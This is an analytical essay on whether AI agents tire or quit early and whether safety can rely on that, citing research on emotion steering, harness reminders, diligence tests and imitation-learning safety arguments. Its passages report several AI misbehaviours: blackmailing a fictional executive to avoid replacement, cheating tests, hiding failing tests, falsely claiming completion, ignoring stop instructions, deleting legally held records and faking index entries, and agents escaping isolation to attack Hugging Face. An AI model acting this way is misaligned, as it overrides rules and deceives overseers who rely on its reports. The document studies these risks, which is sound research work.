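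The same data show that a model can leave a conversation when given an exit, yet answer the request normally when there is none. Depending on the model and method, models left without refusing in up to 13% of conversations. For two of the methods, this figure is an estimate from separate runs with and without the exit. In such cases, a wish to leave has no effect on the amount of work until a developer provides a way to act on it.

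These results don't show whether models become more likely to leave as a conversation goes on. The researchers counted conversations with at least one exit, and longer conversations offer more chances to leave. With a constant 1% chance per message, a model would leave 18% of 20-message conversations but only 1% of single-message ones. Only the rate per message could reveal something like fatigue. Most of the other experiments used conversations of no more than two or three user messages, too short for much work to build up.

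### Boredom

The best-known case of apparent boredom dates from 2024, when Anthropic demonstrated Claude operating a computer. In the middle of a coding task, Claude stopped working and looked at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. A person who did this would probably be bored, but one incident isn't enough to distinguish boredom from a misplaced click or a distracting link. Early computer-using models made many errors of this kind.

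A bored worker wants to do something else, so the tasks a model chooses may be more informative. Anthropic ranked 3,600 tasks by having Opus 4.8 choose between pairs of them. It also rewrote 50 tasks to vary one property at a time, such as difficulty or potential harm.

Opus 4.8 preferred moderately difficult tasks, and its preference fell faster than other models' as tasks got harder. It also had the weakest preference of the models for inventing something new over reproducing existing knowledge. Its favorite tasks were technical problems, including two almost identical ones in which a program mishandled data only on certain days. Its least favorite tasks involved revenge, sabotage and manipulation. Its liking for similar bugs and its relatively weak preference for invention do not suggest that it bores easily.

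The dislike of hard tasks is more relevant to giving up, because a model might do less work on tasks it would not have chosen. Anthropic did not check whether the model acts on its preferences across contexts. An experimenter could test this by assigning tasks the model ranks high and low and counting how many of each it leaves unfinished. The two groups would have to be equally difficult, since models also fail more often on hard tasks.

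A model's stated preferences may not match its choices. In interviews, Opus 4.8 expressed a wish to end conversations, especially with abusive users. But when Anthropic asked it to choose between improvements to its own situation and being more helpful, this ability was among the improvements it picked least often. Both results concern hypothetical choices, and neither involved actual work.

### An emotion vector that changes behavior

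Research on emotions provides better evidence of an internal state that affects a model's work. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarizes a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity typical of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. This let them strengthen or weaken a vector while the model was writing, which is called steering, and see whether the model's behavior changed.

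One set of experiments used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than any correct program could. The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger with each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and fell once the shortcut worked.

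Steering showed that the vector influenced the model's behavior. Across a set of similar tasks, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. In a different test, an early version of the model blackmailed a fictional executive in 22% of runs to avoid being replaced. The "desperate" vector raised that rate and the "calm" vector lowered it.

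The link between behavior and words was much looser. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more often and had outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and free of emotional language. An internal state can therefore lead a model to cut corners without showing in its words. A developer who searches transcripts only for frustrated or weary phrases would miss these cases.

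*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. People describe some situations, such as having failed a test repeatedly, in emotional terms. If the paper is right, steering works to the extent that the emotional description overlaps with the situation that affects the model's behavior.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that part of the original evidence is easy to reproduce without a language model's internal activity. It represented each story as the average of fixed numerical codes for its words. These averages were enough to pick the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. Identifying emotions in stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents anything deeper than vocabulary. This objection doesn't apply to the steering results.

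Steering results can also mislead, because changing a model's internal activity can disrupt it in ways unrelated to the concept under study. In tests of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that even vectors derived from sentences about trains arriving and leaving somewhat affected the model's behavior. Disruption is a less likely explanation for the results of the emotion experiments, because "desperate" and "calm" pushed behavior in opposite directions, whereas general disruption would be more likely to push it the same way both times.

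The experiments measured cheating and blackmail. They did not test whether desperation also makes a model stop early. During a long coding session, however, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude detected that it was using up its token budget. This could be part of what happens inside models that show the "context anxiety" Cognition described.

The "desperate" vector rose with failure and fell with success, without any pause, so it did not behave like an effort limit. The researchers could also strengthen it directly in a model that had done no work. Anthropic describes the vectors as mostly "local", meaning that they reflect the emotion relevant to the current text. Unlike a human author's tiredness, which persists however rested the character is, the vectors follow the character's emotions while Claude writes a story, and may return to Claude's own at the end.

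These findings don't show whether the model feels anything, as Anthropic points out. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In 95% of interviews about its circumstances, Opus 4.8 cautioned that its reports about itself were suspect because it lacks robust introspection. A state could also change the model's behavior without being felt, or be felt without limiting its effort.

A state that responds to failure could still look like fatigue, because long jobs contain more failures than short ones, and those failures may keep the state active as long as they remain in the context window. To tell them apart, an experimenter could give one copy of an agent 200 easy tasks that all succeed and another copy three tasks that all fail, adding enough neutral text to make the histories equally long. Both copies would then start the same new task. If the agent has an effort limit, the first copy should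 be more likely to quit, and an hour's pause before the new task should reduce the difference. If the agent is responding to failure, the second copy should quit more often, with or without the pause.

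## Whether giving up survives training, reminders and restarts

Encouragement or an order may get another hour of work out of a tired person, but the tiredness keeps building until they rest. Early stopping should be hard to remove if language models have a similar limit on effort, and easy to remove if it is a habit. How hard it is to fix is therefore evidence about its cause. The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt. Using a script that sends the agent back to work is a little harder, and retraining the model is much harder than either.

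### Telling the model to keep going

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommends that anyone using the model as an agent remind it to keep going until the user's request is completely resolved, to look things up with tools rather than guess, and to plan before each action and reflect on the result. OpenAI credits the three reminders together with raising GPT-4.1's score by close to 20% on its internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software.

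Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this gain came from "keep going". The guide attributes about 4% to explicit planning, which leaves roughly 16% for the other two reminders if the effects add together. It's also unclear whether the 20% means a fifth of the earlier score or 20 percentage points, though either would be a large gain from a few lines of text. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems at its best, so without the reminders it would have solved about 46% on the first reading and 35% on the second.

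According to OpenAI, the reminders turn a chatbot-like model into a more eager agent. A chatbot answers and hands control back to the user, which is right in a conversation but looks like quitting in the middle of a long job. That habit would affect the model from its first message, before any work had built up. People also work harder when asked, so the result doesn't rule out an effort limit, but it does show that GPT-4.1 had been stopping when it could have done more.

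### Taking away the option to stop

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a stronger remedy in *PaperBench*. They asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers, writing all the code themselves, with up to 12 hours for each paper. A language model graded the attempts against 8,316 requirements.

In the first version of the experiment, an agent could end its run at any time. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently did so early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. These models included OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the second version, the researchers removed this option, rewrote the prompt so that the agent would work in small steps, and ran three of the models.

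| Model | Score when it could end the run | Score when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

o1 and o3-mini, which had been quitting early, improved a great deal, while Claude, which had not, got worse. This is what we would expect if early stopping had been holding back o1 and o3-mini but not Claude. However, the new setup changed the prompt as well as removing the option to stop, so the results don't isolate the effect of either change. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompt suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have come out ahead if they had removed the option to stop and changed nothing else.

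Raising o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 increased its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. On three of the papers, the researchers also tested people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning. o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours of work. At 48 hours, the best human attempts scored 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

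Starace and colleagues think o1's score levelled off after an hour because it wrote a lot of code quickly and then failed to work out how to improve it. The same plateau could be mistaken for fatigue. The people certainly got tired in 48 hours of work, but they still made better use of the later hours than o1 did. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could take the half-finished code after ten hours and give it to a fresh copy of the agent with no history. If the long history caused the plateau, the fresh copy should make quick progress, but if the remaining work was too hard for the model, it should get stuck in the same place.

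Forcing an agent to continue therefore prevents it from stopping early but doesn't give it the skill to use the extra time. Much of what looks like a lack of stamina in these runs was a lack of ability, and better models may not have this problem.

### Sending the agent back to work

Developers can get much the same effect without changing the agent by having the harness resend the task whenever the agent stops. In 2025, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley popularized an extreme version called "Ralph", a one-line script that gives a coding agent the same written instructions over and over. Each round starts with an empty context window, so the agent reads the files it left behind to find out what it has already done. The loop runs until a person stops it.

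More careful versions check whether work remains. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide to a model released in September 2026, covers unattended tasks among other things. According to ITHome's *Opus 5.5 干一半就开溜*, a Chinese account of the guide, developers had found that the new model tended to stop partway through a job and wait. ITHome lists four forms of this:

- The model writes a long summary and announces its next step, but doesn't take it.
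- It offers to continue if the user has no objection, and waits for an answer from someone who may be asleep.
- It lists decisions for the user to make, although by its own account none of them prevents it from carrying on.
- It pauses to report because the turn has become long or because it has reached a milestone.

In each case the model ends its turn with plain text, without calling another tool. Many older harnesses take this to mean the job is done and end the run. ITHome concludes that the model was not slacking and that the program had ended the run. That is a little generous, since a model that announces its next step and doesn't take it has stopped, whatever the harness does afterwards. But the harness is wrong to treat a progress report as the end of the job.

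The guide's remedies don't rely on the model to decide when the job is finished. The model keeps a checklist, and if it ends a turn with open items and doesn't explain what is blocking them, the harness sends it a message listing those items and telling it to continue. Alternatively, a smaller model checks the work against criteria written in advance and returns the reasons it falls short. Developers can also use the system prompt to describe the four unwanted kinds of stop and the acceptable ones, such as when the model can't proceed without the user. If the model is still stuck in the same place after two or three automatic messages, the harness should stop and call in a person.

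Such reminders can greatly increase the share of runs that finish. Suppose a job has ten checkpoints, and the agent has a 20% chance of quitting at each. Only about 11% of runs finish (0.8^10). Now suppose the harness sends up to six reminders after each stop, and each reminder independently has a 20% chance of failing. A stop is final only if all six fail, so the chance of a final stop at each checkpoint is 0.2 × 0.2^6, or about 1 in 78,000. Over 99.9% of runs then finish, with an average of only two and a half reminders per run.

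This result depends on each reminder working independently of the others. If the agent stops for the same reason each time and the reminder doesn't address that reason, the sixth reminder will fail just as the first did. The table gives the share of runs that finish in the two extreme cases and in one between them, where reminders work as before on half of all stops and never work on the other half.

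| Reminders allowed per stop | Every stop can yield | Half the stops never yield | No stop ever yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 66% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 | 92% | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 98% | 35% | 11% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 35% | 11% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first two or three reminders. An agent that is still stuck after those probably has a problem that more reminders won't solve, which supports the advice to call in a person at that point.

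Real agents have both kinds of stop. An agent that pauses to ask permission needs only a "yes" to continue, and each pause is unrelated to the last. An agent that lacks a password, or faces a task with no solution, will fail after every reminder. An agent that has concluded the reminder is mistaken may also fail each time, and Opus 4.8 reached that conclusion when it set out to hide its failing tests. The stop hook that Opus 4.7 ignored was also an automatic reminder.

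An agent with an effort limit would fall in the right-hand column, or do worse. Reminding an exhausted worker doesn't remove the exhaustion, and each extra hour should make the next stop more likely and the next reminder less effective. An experimenter could test this with logs from harnesses of this kind by comparing how often a reminder gets the agent working again in the first hour and in the tenth, separating stops with an external obstacle from those without one.

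Sean Heintz, a software developer at the legal technology company Clio, gave Opus 5.5 a task covering six code repositories and left it overnight. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that it stayed on task for over 18 hours and that the result needed little reworking. He is one satisfied early tester, and he doesn't mention whether his harness sent reminders. The same model stopped after a progress report for other developers. Variation in the task, the prompt or the harness could explain the difference, but a fixed limit inside the model would not.

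### Training the habit away

Prompts and loops work around the tendency to give up without removing it. Training could remove it, as Anthropic tried to do by telling Haiku 4.5 how much context it had left. The company has since published several tests of diligence, meaning whether a model does the checking a task calls for.

In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes a "lazy investigation" test built on small, deliberately misleading programs. For example, a function might accept a number but silently cap it before using it. To find the value the program ends up with, the model has to follow the code through several files. If it guesses from the variable names, it gets the wrong answer. Opus 4.7 answered wrongly 25% of the time, while Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, gave no wrong answers.

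The improvement suggests that corner-cutting of this kind is not built into language models. The cause of the improvement is unclear, since Opus 4.8 may be better at reading code as well as more willing to read it. A stronger reason for caution is that Anthropic calls its diligence tests relatively simple "toy" evaluations and warns that they are too short to predict much about long sessions, where Claude is most likely to cut corners. A model that sometimes fails can also get a perfect score on a small test. If a test had 20 problems, for example, a model with a true error rate of 14% would do so about one time in twenty.

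Other results from the same model support the warning. The testers complained that it stopped early, and Anthropic published five examples of it falling short of human researchers and labelled two of them "cheap verification skipped". So a model can score perfectly on a diligence test and still skip checks or stop early in real work.

A related test measured whether models are honest about unfinished tasks. Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session that had partly failed, for instance because tests did not pass or a requested feature was missing, and asked for a summary. Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems 3.7% of the time. Anthropic gives a rate of 27.6% for Mythos Preview but also describes the difference as fivefold, which would put Mythos Preview's rate nearer 19%. The improvement is large on either figure. But the test can't show whether the models would have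 finished the tasks, because Anthropic asked for a summary to keep them from going back to work.

The Opus 5 system card, published two months later, also has a "lazy investigation" test, but a different one. Anthropic asked models to find out why a job on a computer cluster was failing and to take the right corrective action. The evidence was confusing, and a hasty model might take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the correct conclusion every time. But the correct action was always to do nothing, so a model that gave up at once would also avoid the error the test was designed to catch. Anthropic notes that the older Opus 4.7 beat the newer Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant to act, not because it was more thorough. Opus 5's perfect score is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't give up.

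External pilot users of Opus 5 found that it sometimes did less than they asked, by investigating too little or not completing their instructions. In the same period, Anthropic's staff reported the reverse, with the model reconsidering its answers in a loop and repeating checks, especially at higher effort settings. A worker with an effort limit might skimp on some tasks, but would be unlikely to spend hours repeating finished ones.

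The training records show the skimping in more detail. Anthropic had language models summarize about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest concerning pattern was a confident final answer that the model's reasoning could not support. In one episode, the model had to match the pattern on a folded cube to its unfolded sides. It noted in its reasoning that this was a classic problem and that the usual answer was B, and it settled on B without working the problem out. It then described to the user an analysis of the edges that it had never done. Its reasoning had stopped after a few lines, so tiredness could not have built up.

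According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, which fit the question better than its earlier tests. The impossible tasks are useful because the right behavior is to stop and explain why. A model trained never to quit would fail them, and so might one that claims success in order to be finished. The model's system card also claims gains in long professional tasks, but the complaints that ITHome reports came within days of the release.

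False claims of completion seem to be declining. In its public Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. The company also compared Sonnet 5.5 with Sonnet 5 in about 4,100 simulated sessions, looking for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including claiming to have finished a task that was not done. Sonnet 5.5 did better on all of them except evasiveness about sensitive political or social topics. An agent that stops early and admits it would also do well on this measure, so the decline does not necessarily mean that models stop less often.

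### What time horizons can add

METR's 50% time horizon gives indirect evidence about persistence. It measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. METR estimates that this horizon has grown from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers its current tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

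A model that completes half of all tasks that take people 16 hours can have given up on at most the other half. If its chance of quitting stays constant throughout a task, that chance is at most about 4% per hour of human work. The true rate could be far lower, because the failures also include wrong answers, misunderstandings and runs that hit a limit. For GPT-4, the same reasoning allows a 50% chance of quitting within the first few minutes' worth of human work, so we can conclude almost nothing about how persistent it was.

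A longer horizon therefore shows that the model stops early rarely enough to succeed on longer tasks. It doesn't show that the model has become more willing to continue, since it may just make fewer mistakes or work faster. METR's tasks also have scoring rules, while in ordinary work the agent often has to judge when it is finished, and many complaints about early stopping come from such work. METR (2026) later tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release to assess how much the model might speed up AI research at Anthropic. The assessment relied mainly on the model's capabilities on long, difficult tasks and did not try to judge its alignment, so it also concerns what the model can do more than whether it will keep going.

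### Running a rested copy

If a future machine really does tire, it will most likely be an emulated human mind, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think and act as that person would. If people tire because glutamate builds up in the brain, a faithful emulation would reproduce the build-up and have a real effort limit. Nobody has demonstrated such a limit in a language model.

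The limit would still do little to hold back whoever ran the emulation. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works through the consequences of easy copying. An emulation is a file, so an operator can save it at any moment and start as many copies from that moment as the hardware allows. Hanson calls a copy made for a short task a "spur"; it works for a few hours and then ends or retires. An operator could save a worker on a good morning after a holiday and begin every task from that state. Hanson also expects emulated minds to grow less flexible over decades of experience, and younger copies to replace them.

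In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) considers whether the copies would accept this. Most people would object to being switched off at the end of a shift so that a fresher version of themselves could take over. Shulman argues that competition would favor groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Most people's reluctance would be a weak obstacle, because even if only a few people in the world accepted the arrangement, operators could run a million copies of those few.

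The main drawback of starting from a rested copy is that it remembers nothing that happened after the file was saved. Suppose an emulated mind, which tires as quickly as a person does, works well for eight hours, and each new copy spends its first half hour reading its predecessor's notes. A job that takes 80 hours of useful work then needs 11 copies. If they run one after another without a break, they finish in about 85 and a half hours, or three and a half days, so tiredness hardly slows the job. One person working eight hours a day would need two working weeks.

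Handing over is harder when the work depends on knowledge that people can't easily write down, such as a feel for which approach is promising. Each copy might then lose much more than half an hour. Rest also doesn't relieve discouragement that comes from the task. If the first copy quits because the problem looks hopeless, an identical second copy may well reach the same view, just as a repeated reminder fails when the cause of the stop hasn't changed. An operator could leave the failures out of the notes, but the new copy might then repeat them.

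Language models are much easier to restart. The weights are already a saved copy, so clearing the context window instantly returns the model to its starting state. The model doesn't have to consent, and the harness can restart it every hour as easily as every week. Huntley's loop restarts it every round. So even if a long history did wear a model down, that would limit only the current session, not the whole project.

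### A fault that keeps coming back

Early stopping has persisted despite these remedies. People have complained about it in models from GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 in 2026, although Opus 4.5 had mostly lost Sonnet 4.5's tendency to rush to finish. Giving up may therefore be harder to remove than the success of any single remedy suggests.

Early stopping has recurred in forms that differ too much for one persistent cause to explain them easily. Sonnet 4.5 misjudged how much space it had left, whereas ITHome attributes Opus 5.5's stops to its tendency to report progress, which Anthropic had advertised as an improvement. The problem may keep returning because each new model is trained with new rewards, and a change meant to make it more concise, careful or communicative can teach it another reason to end its turn.

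The same models also sometimes persist when they should stop. Anthropic's review of Opus 4.8's training found episodes in which the model retried a failed action many times. In internal use, some instructions explicitly told it not to retry requests that a server had rejected for exceeding a rate limit. It sometimes retried anyway, reasoning in one case that giving up would throw away good results.

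Giving up early could be very common among models and still not be a dependable limit. A dependable limit has to hold on the tasks that matter, in every model someone might choose, and against people who want to remove it. Suppose each new model had a 90% chance of stopping early, independently of the others. The chance that all of the next ten would do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and a person who wanted a persistent agent would need only one exception. If there were none, they could write a loop that restarts the model whenever it stops. Developers also have strong reason to build persistent models, because customers pay for finished work and complain when they don't get it.

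## Whether safety can rest on an AI that gives up

A fraud that takes two years needs someone who will work on it for two years. Most people would get tired, bored or discouraged before then, and an AI that quits as people do would drop it too. This is the human-ceiling argument applied to effort. It has four premises:

1. The system does what a person would do in the same situation.
2. People get tired, bored or discouraged, and abandon many long projects.
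3. Causing great harm takes a long project.
4. Once the system abandons a harmful project, the danger is over.

If all four hold, an imitator's harmful projects would usually lapse, as people's do.

Someone can accept the general human-ceiling argument and still think that tiredness adds nothing to safety, because people may be fairly safe for other reasons, such as conscience, fear of punishment or limited ability.

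### What defenders of human-like AI rely on

The proposal closest to this argument is Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Conjecture, an AI safety company, wants to build systems that are "as safe as humans, for the same reasons". Its engineers would reproduce human reasoning in parts they understand, without simulating a brain, and keep the system's abilities within the human range. The advantage is that societies have long experience of what people can do and how they go wrong, and their laws assume human limits. Conjecture would consider the project successful if an organization could replace a person with such a system without drastically changing the organization's behavior.

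The proposal does not depend on tiredness. Conjecture expects that designers can largely leave out emotions, values and desires. It cites speedrunners, who work extremely hard to finish video games as fast as possible, as evidence that people can direct their effort at almost any goal. Only a footnote comes close to discussing tiredness, by adding emotional constraints to the limits that laws assume. If boredom is one of these constraints, a system without emotions would lack that limit. A later Conjecture page describes building the system from components trained for specific, predictable tasks, so its limits would come from the design.

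In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, the computer scientists Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. They also argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and then accepted extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation, and training pushes it toward being indistinguishable from a person.

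Cohen and Hutter come closest to discussing fatigue when they call human planning "a bit lazy". They mean that people settle for a fairly good plan and don't use every resource they could get, which would be just as true of someone who never tired. They also point out that even very thorough people, such as an author who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper, don't try to take over the world to make sure they succeed. Their argument would therefore be only slightly weaker if the imitator never got tired. A bigger weakness is that nobody has ever had the power to control all of humanity, so no record of human behavior shows what people would do with it.

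The best support for the fatigue version is a mathematical result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The paper's imitator learns while it works, from a person it can ask at any step. It keeps many models of how that person behaves and uses those that best fit the person's past actions. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose one of these models gives a 97% chance of carrying on and a 3% chance of quitting, while another gives 90% and 10%. The imitator carries on with probability 90%, quits with probability 3%, and asks with probability 7%.

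Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event, such as the completion of a two-year fraud, would be unlikely with the person choosing every action, its probability has an upper limit when the imitator takes over. The proof allows the person's behavior to depend on the whole history, so it covers someone who becomes more likely to quit as the work drags on. But it doesn't require the person to tire, and it applies equally to someone who avoids fraud for moral reasons.

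The guarantee assumes that one of the imitator's models describes the person correctly and that the person is always available to answer. Another problem is that the imitator would see few examples of a tired person quitting. In a simulated travel agency, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or 1.5% of the time. A real person who made so few of the choices would stay rested, so their answers would show the imitator how a rested person acts.

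### The premises for a pure imitator

How closely an imitator matches human behavior depends on its training data. An imitator trained on records of chess games can learn to resign, but one trained on published text would probably quit far less often than people do. A system can therefore write very much like a person and still lack the tendency to give up on which this safety argument depends.

Most individuals abandon long projects, but companies, armies and criminal gangs finish them by replacing the people who leave. Some individuals also persist to the end, and an AI that imitates people perfectly will persist as often as people do. If one person in 1,000 would finish a certain harmful project, each run of this AI has a 0.1% chance of finishing it. The chance that at least one run finishes is about 63% with 1,000 independent runs and over 99% with 5,000. An operator needs only enough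 computers to start that many runs, instead of having to recruit 5,000 people.

An AI can also do great harm without a long project. An agent with access to a hospital's records could delete them with one command, before any fatigue set in.

The danger may also continue after the system quits, because an operator can send a reminder or start a fresh copy. Half-finished work can also do damage. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that canceled a traveler's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. An agent that gave up at that point would leave the traveler with no flight.

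### The premises with reinforcement learning added

Cohen and Hutter's reassurance covers imitators but not reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They think such agents could plausibly cause human extinction.

Today's language models combine the two kinds of training. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), all the leading ones are reinforcement learning agents, and the penalty described earlier keeps them close to a purely predictive model. The hope is that an agent kept close to a model of human behavior will not do anything a person wouldn't.

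That penalty does little to stop an agent from becoming more persistent, because people sometimes persist. If people have a 3% chance of quitting at each step of a 100-step job, they finish it about 5% of the time. The formula given earlier for a single choice also works for whole runs. If training gives one point for finishing and the strength of the penalty, β, is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of finishing by e^(1/0.2), or about 148, so the trained agent finishes 88% of the time.

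The same penalty is much better at holding back behavior that people almost never show. If a person's chance of doing something is one in a billion, multiplying the odds by 148 raises it only to about one in seven million. Quitting is therefore one of the first human limits to disappear when developers reward finished work.

The penalty may not even prevent inhuman behavior. Cohen and colleagues show that it no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the predictive model is Bayesian, meaning it weighs many hypotheses by how well they fit the data. So defenders of the human-ceiling argument can't assume that a model inherits human limits just because its training began with imitation.

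### Agents told to keep going

If agents break fewer rules because they give up, making them persist should lead them to break more. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this at the AI laboratory of the South Korean internet company NAVER in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*. They wrote three tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule in the task's own documents.

The first task was to bring a store of records below its size limit, which required deleting records under a legal hold. The second was to release a new software version, although the release manager had not given the required approval. The third was to send a partner a customer list that included people whose data a privacy policy did not allow the company to share. In every case the agent could stop, report the problem and leave everything intact.

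Lee and colleagues made agents more persistent by changing the harness. They added an instruction to see the task through to completion and had the harness tell the agent to keep going, up to six times, whenever it tried to stop before reaching the goal. The share of runs with rule violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models, with an increase in every model.

They also tested four kinds of scripted user, all with the persistence harness on. The user sent a message whenever the agent marked a step of its plan as complete or tried to stop. The table shows the share of runs with a violation, separately for three open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download, and one commercial model.

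| Condition | Open-weights models (144 runs each) | Commercial model (48 runs each) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, normal harness | 38.9% | 0% |
| Agent alone, told to keep going | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| User who gives no response | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| User who says to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| User who says they trust the agent | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| User who asks for reasons | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The violations were clear. Under a rule in a configuration file, only the release manager could change a certain setting, but agents changed it to get the software released. One agent deleted files under the legal hold, then added fake entries to the index so the records would appear to be there. Others raised the size limit so the store no longer exceeded it.

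Lee and colleagues conclude that a questioning user makes agents safer. Comparing these agents with agents left alone exaggerates the benefit of questioning, because the conditions with a user also paused the agent for approval before its first change to a file or database. Violations fell from 68.8% for agents left alone to 47.2% with a "silent" user, who sent only a note that there was no response. With a user who asked for reasons, the rate was 41.7%, a further drop of only eight runs out of 144, which could easily be chance. The difference between the questioning user and the trusting user is much clearer, at 41.7% against 65.3%.

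Instructing an agent to keep notes can reduce violations, though by less than a questioning user does. Lee and colleagues asked agents working alone to record what they were doing and the basis for each decision. In the three models they tested this way, violations fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% for the same models with a questioning user. One of the three, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the notes in every run but broke the rules exactly as often as before.

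The study has several limits. It covers only one commercial model, because several commercial services did not allow the harness to send reminders mid-conversation. The users followed scripts. The normal harness already told agents to keep working until the task was complete, so no condition was free of pressure. Lee and colleagues also excluded 254 runs, mostly because the model returned no content. If some of those empty responses were a way of giving up, excluding them made agents look more likely to break rules than they were.

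The biggest limit is that Lee and colleagues added persistence with prompts, and they do not claim that persistence instilled by training has the same effects. The tasks also offered no honest way to succeed, so the results apply only to jobs an agent should leave unfinished.

The study gives the human-ceiling argument some support, because open-weights agents under the normal harness broke no rule in about 61% of runs. But an ordinary request to finish the job, made through a one-line instruction and a few reminders, cut that share to about 31%, so the safeguard is weak. The agents also didn't need to be tired to stop safely, since the rules themselves gave them a reason to stop.

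### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, in which the flaw they had to use could not produce the required attack. These agents should have reported failure, but many persisted and looked for ways to cheat.

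The agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. METR's report repeats OpenAI's description of the model as "highly-persistent".

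The attack slowed after a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time on July 12, for reasons METR does not know. METR also attributes the drop in activity partly to the lack of useful results, which is the closest the incident came to agents getting discouraged. By then the agents had been communicating for more than three days.

One incident without a comparison group can't show how much of the behavior came from persistence. The agents could also copy one another's plans, and they had a strong incentive to please a scorer. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behavior. Still, relying on discouragement to stop these agents would have failed. People most often give up when a task is impossible, but the impossibility led these agents to look for other routes.

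### Checks and safety work left unfinished

Even where giving up prevents harm, it also interrupts useful work, including work that keeps AI systems safe. Lee and colleagues ran their three open-weights models on ten hard optimization problems that involved no rule-breaking. The persistence prompts that had led agents to break rules on other tasks raised tool use from 12.8 to 32.5 calls per run, and the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to agents checking their answers more, not searching for them better.

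Suppose a company uses an agent to review code, and it behaves as Claude reportedly did when it opened 11 of 80 files and reported on all of them. If a single dangerous fault is equally likely to be in any of the 80 files, there is an 86% chance that the agent never opens the file containing it. The company would be worse off than with no review, because it would believe that the code was safe.

Early stopping may well impair safety work more than harmful projects. A criminal whose agent drops a fraud halfway can see that the money has not arrived, and will restart it. But if a company's agent skips most of a safety check, the company may see only a report that everything is fine. People correct early stopping when they notice it, so it is most likely to persist in work that nobody looks at closely, which often includes safety checks.

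Tiredness would not make an agent quit harmful projects but finish safety reviews. A tired worker gives up on good and bad projects alike, and may give up on dull checking sooner than on an exciting crime. An agent could in principle quit only the harmful projects, but it would have to recognize which ones are harmful.

### Budgets of time and steps

The simplest deliberate limit is a budget. The harness ends a run after a fixed time, number of steps or amount of computing, whatever the agent is doing. A 50-step limit ends every run by step 50, whereas with only an inherited 3% chance of quitting at each step, about 22% of runs would still be going after 50 steps and about two in every 1,000 after 200.

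Anyone can test a budget by giving an agent an endless task and checking whether the harness stops it at the limit. Whoever runs the harness sets that limit. Users can't raise it if a company runs the harness on its own servers, but they can quickly change it if they run the harness themselves.

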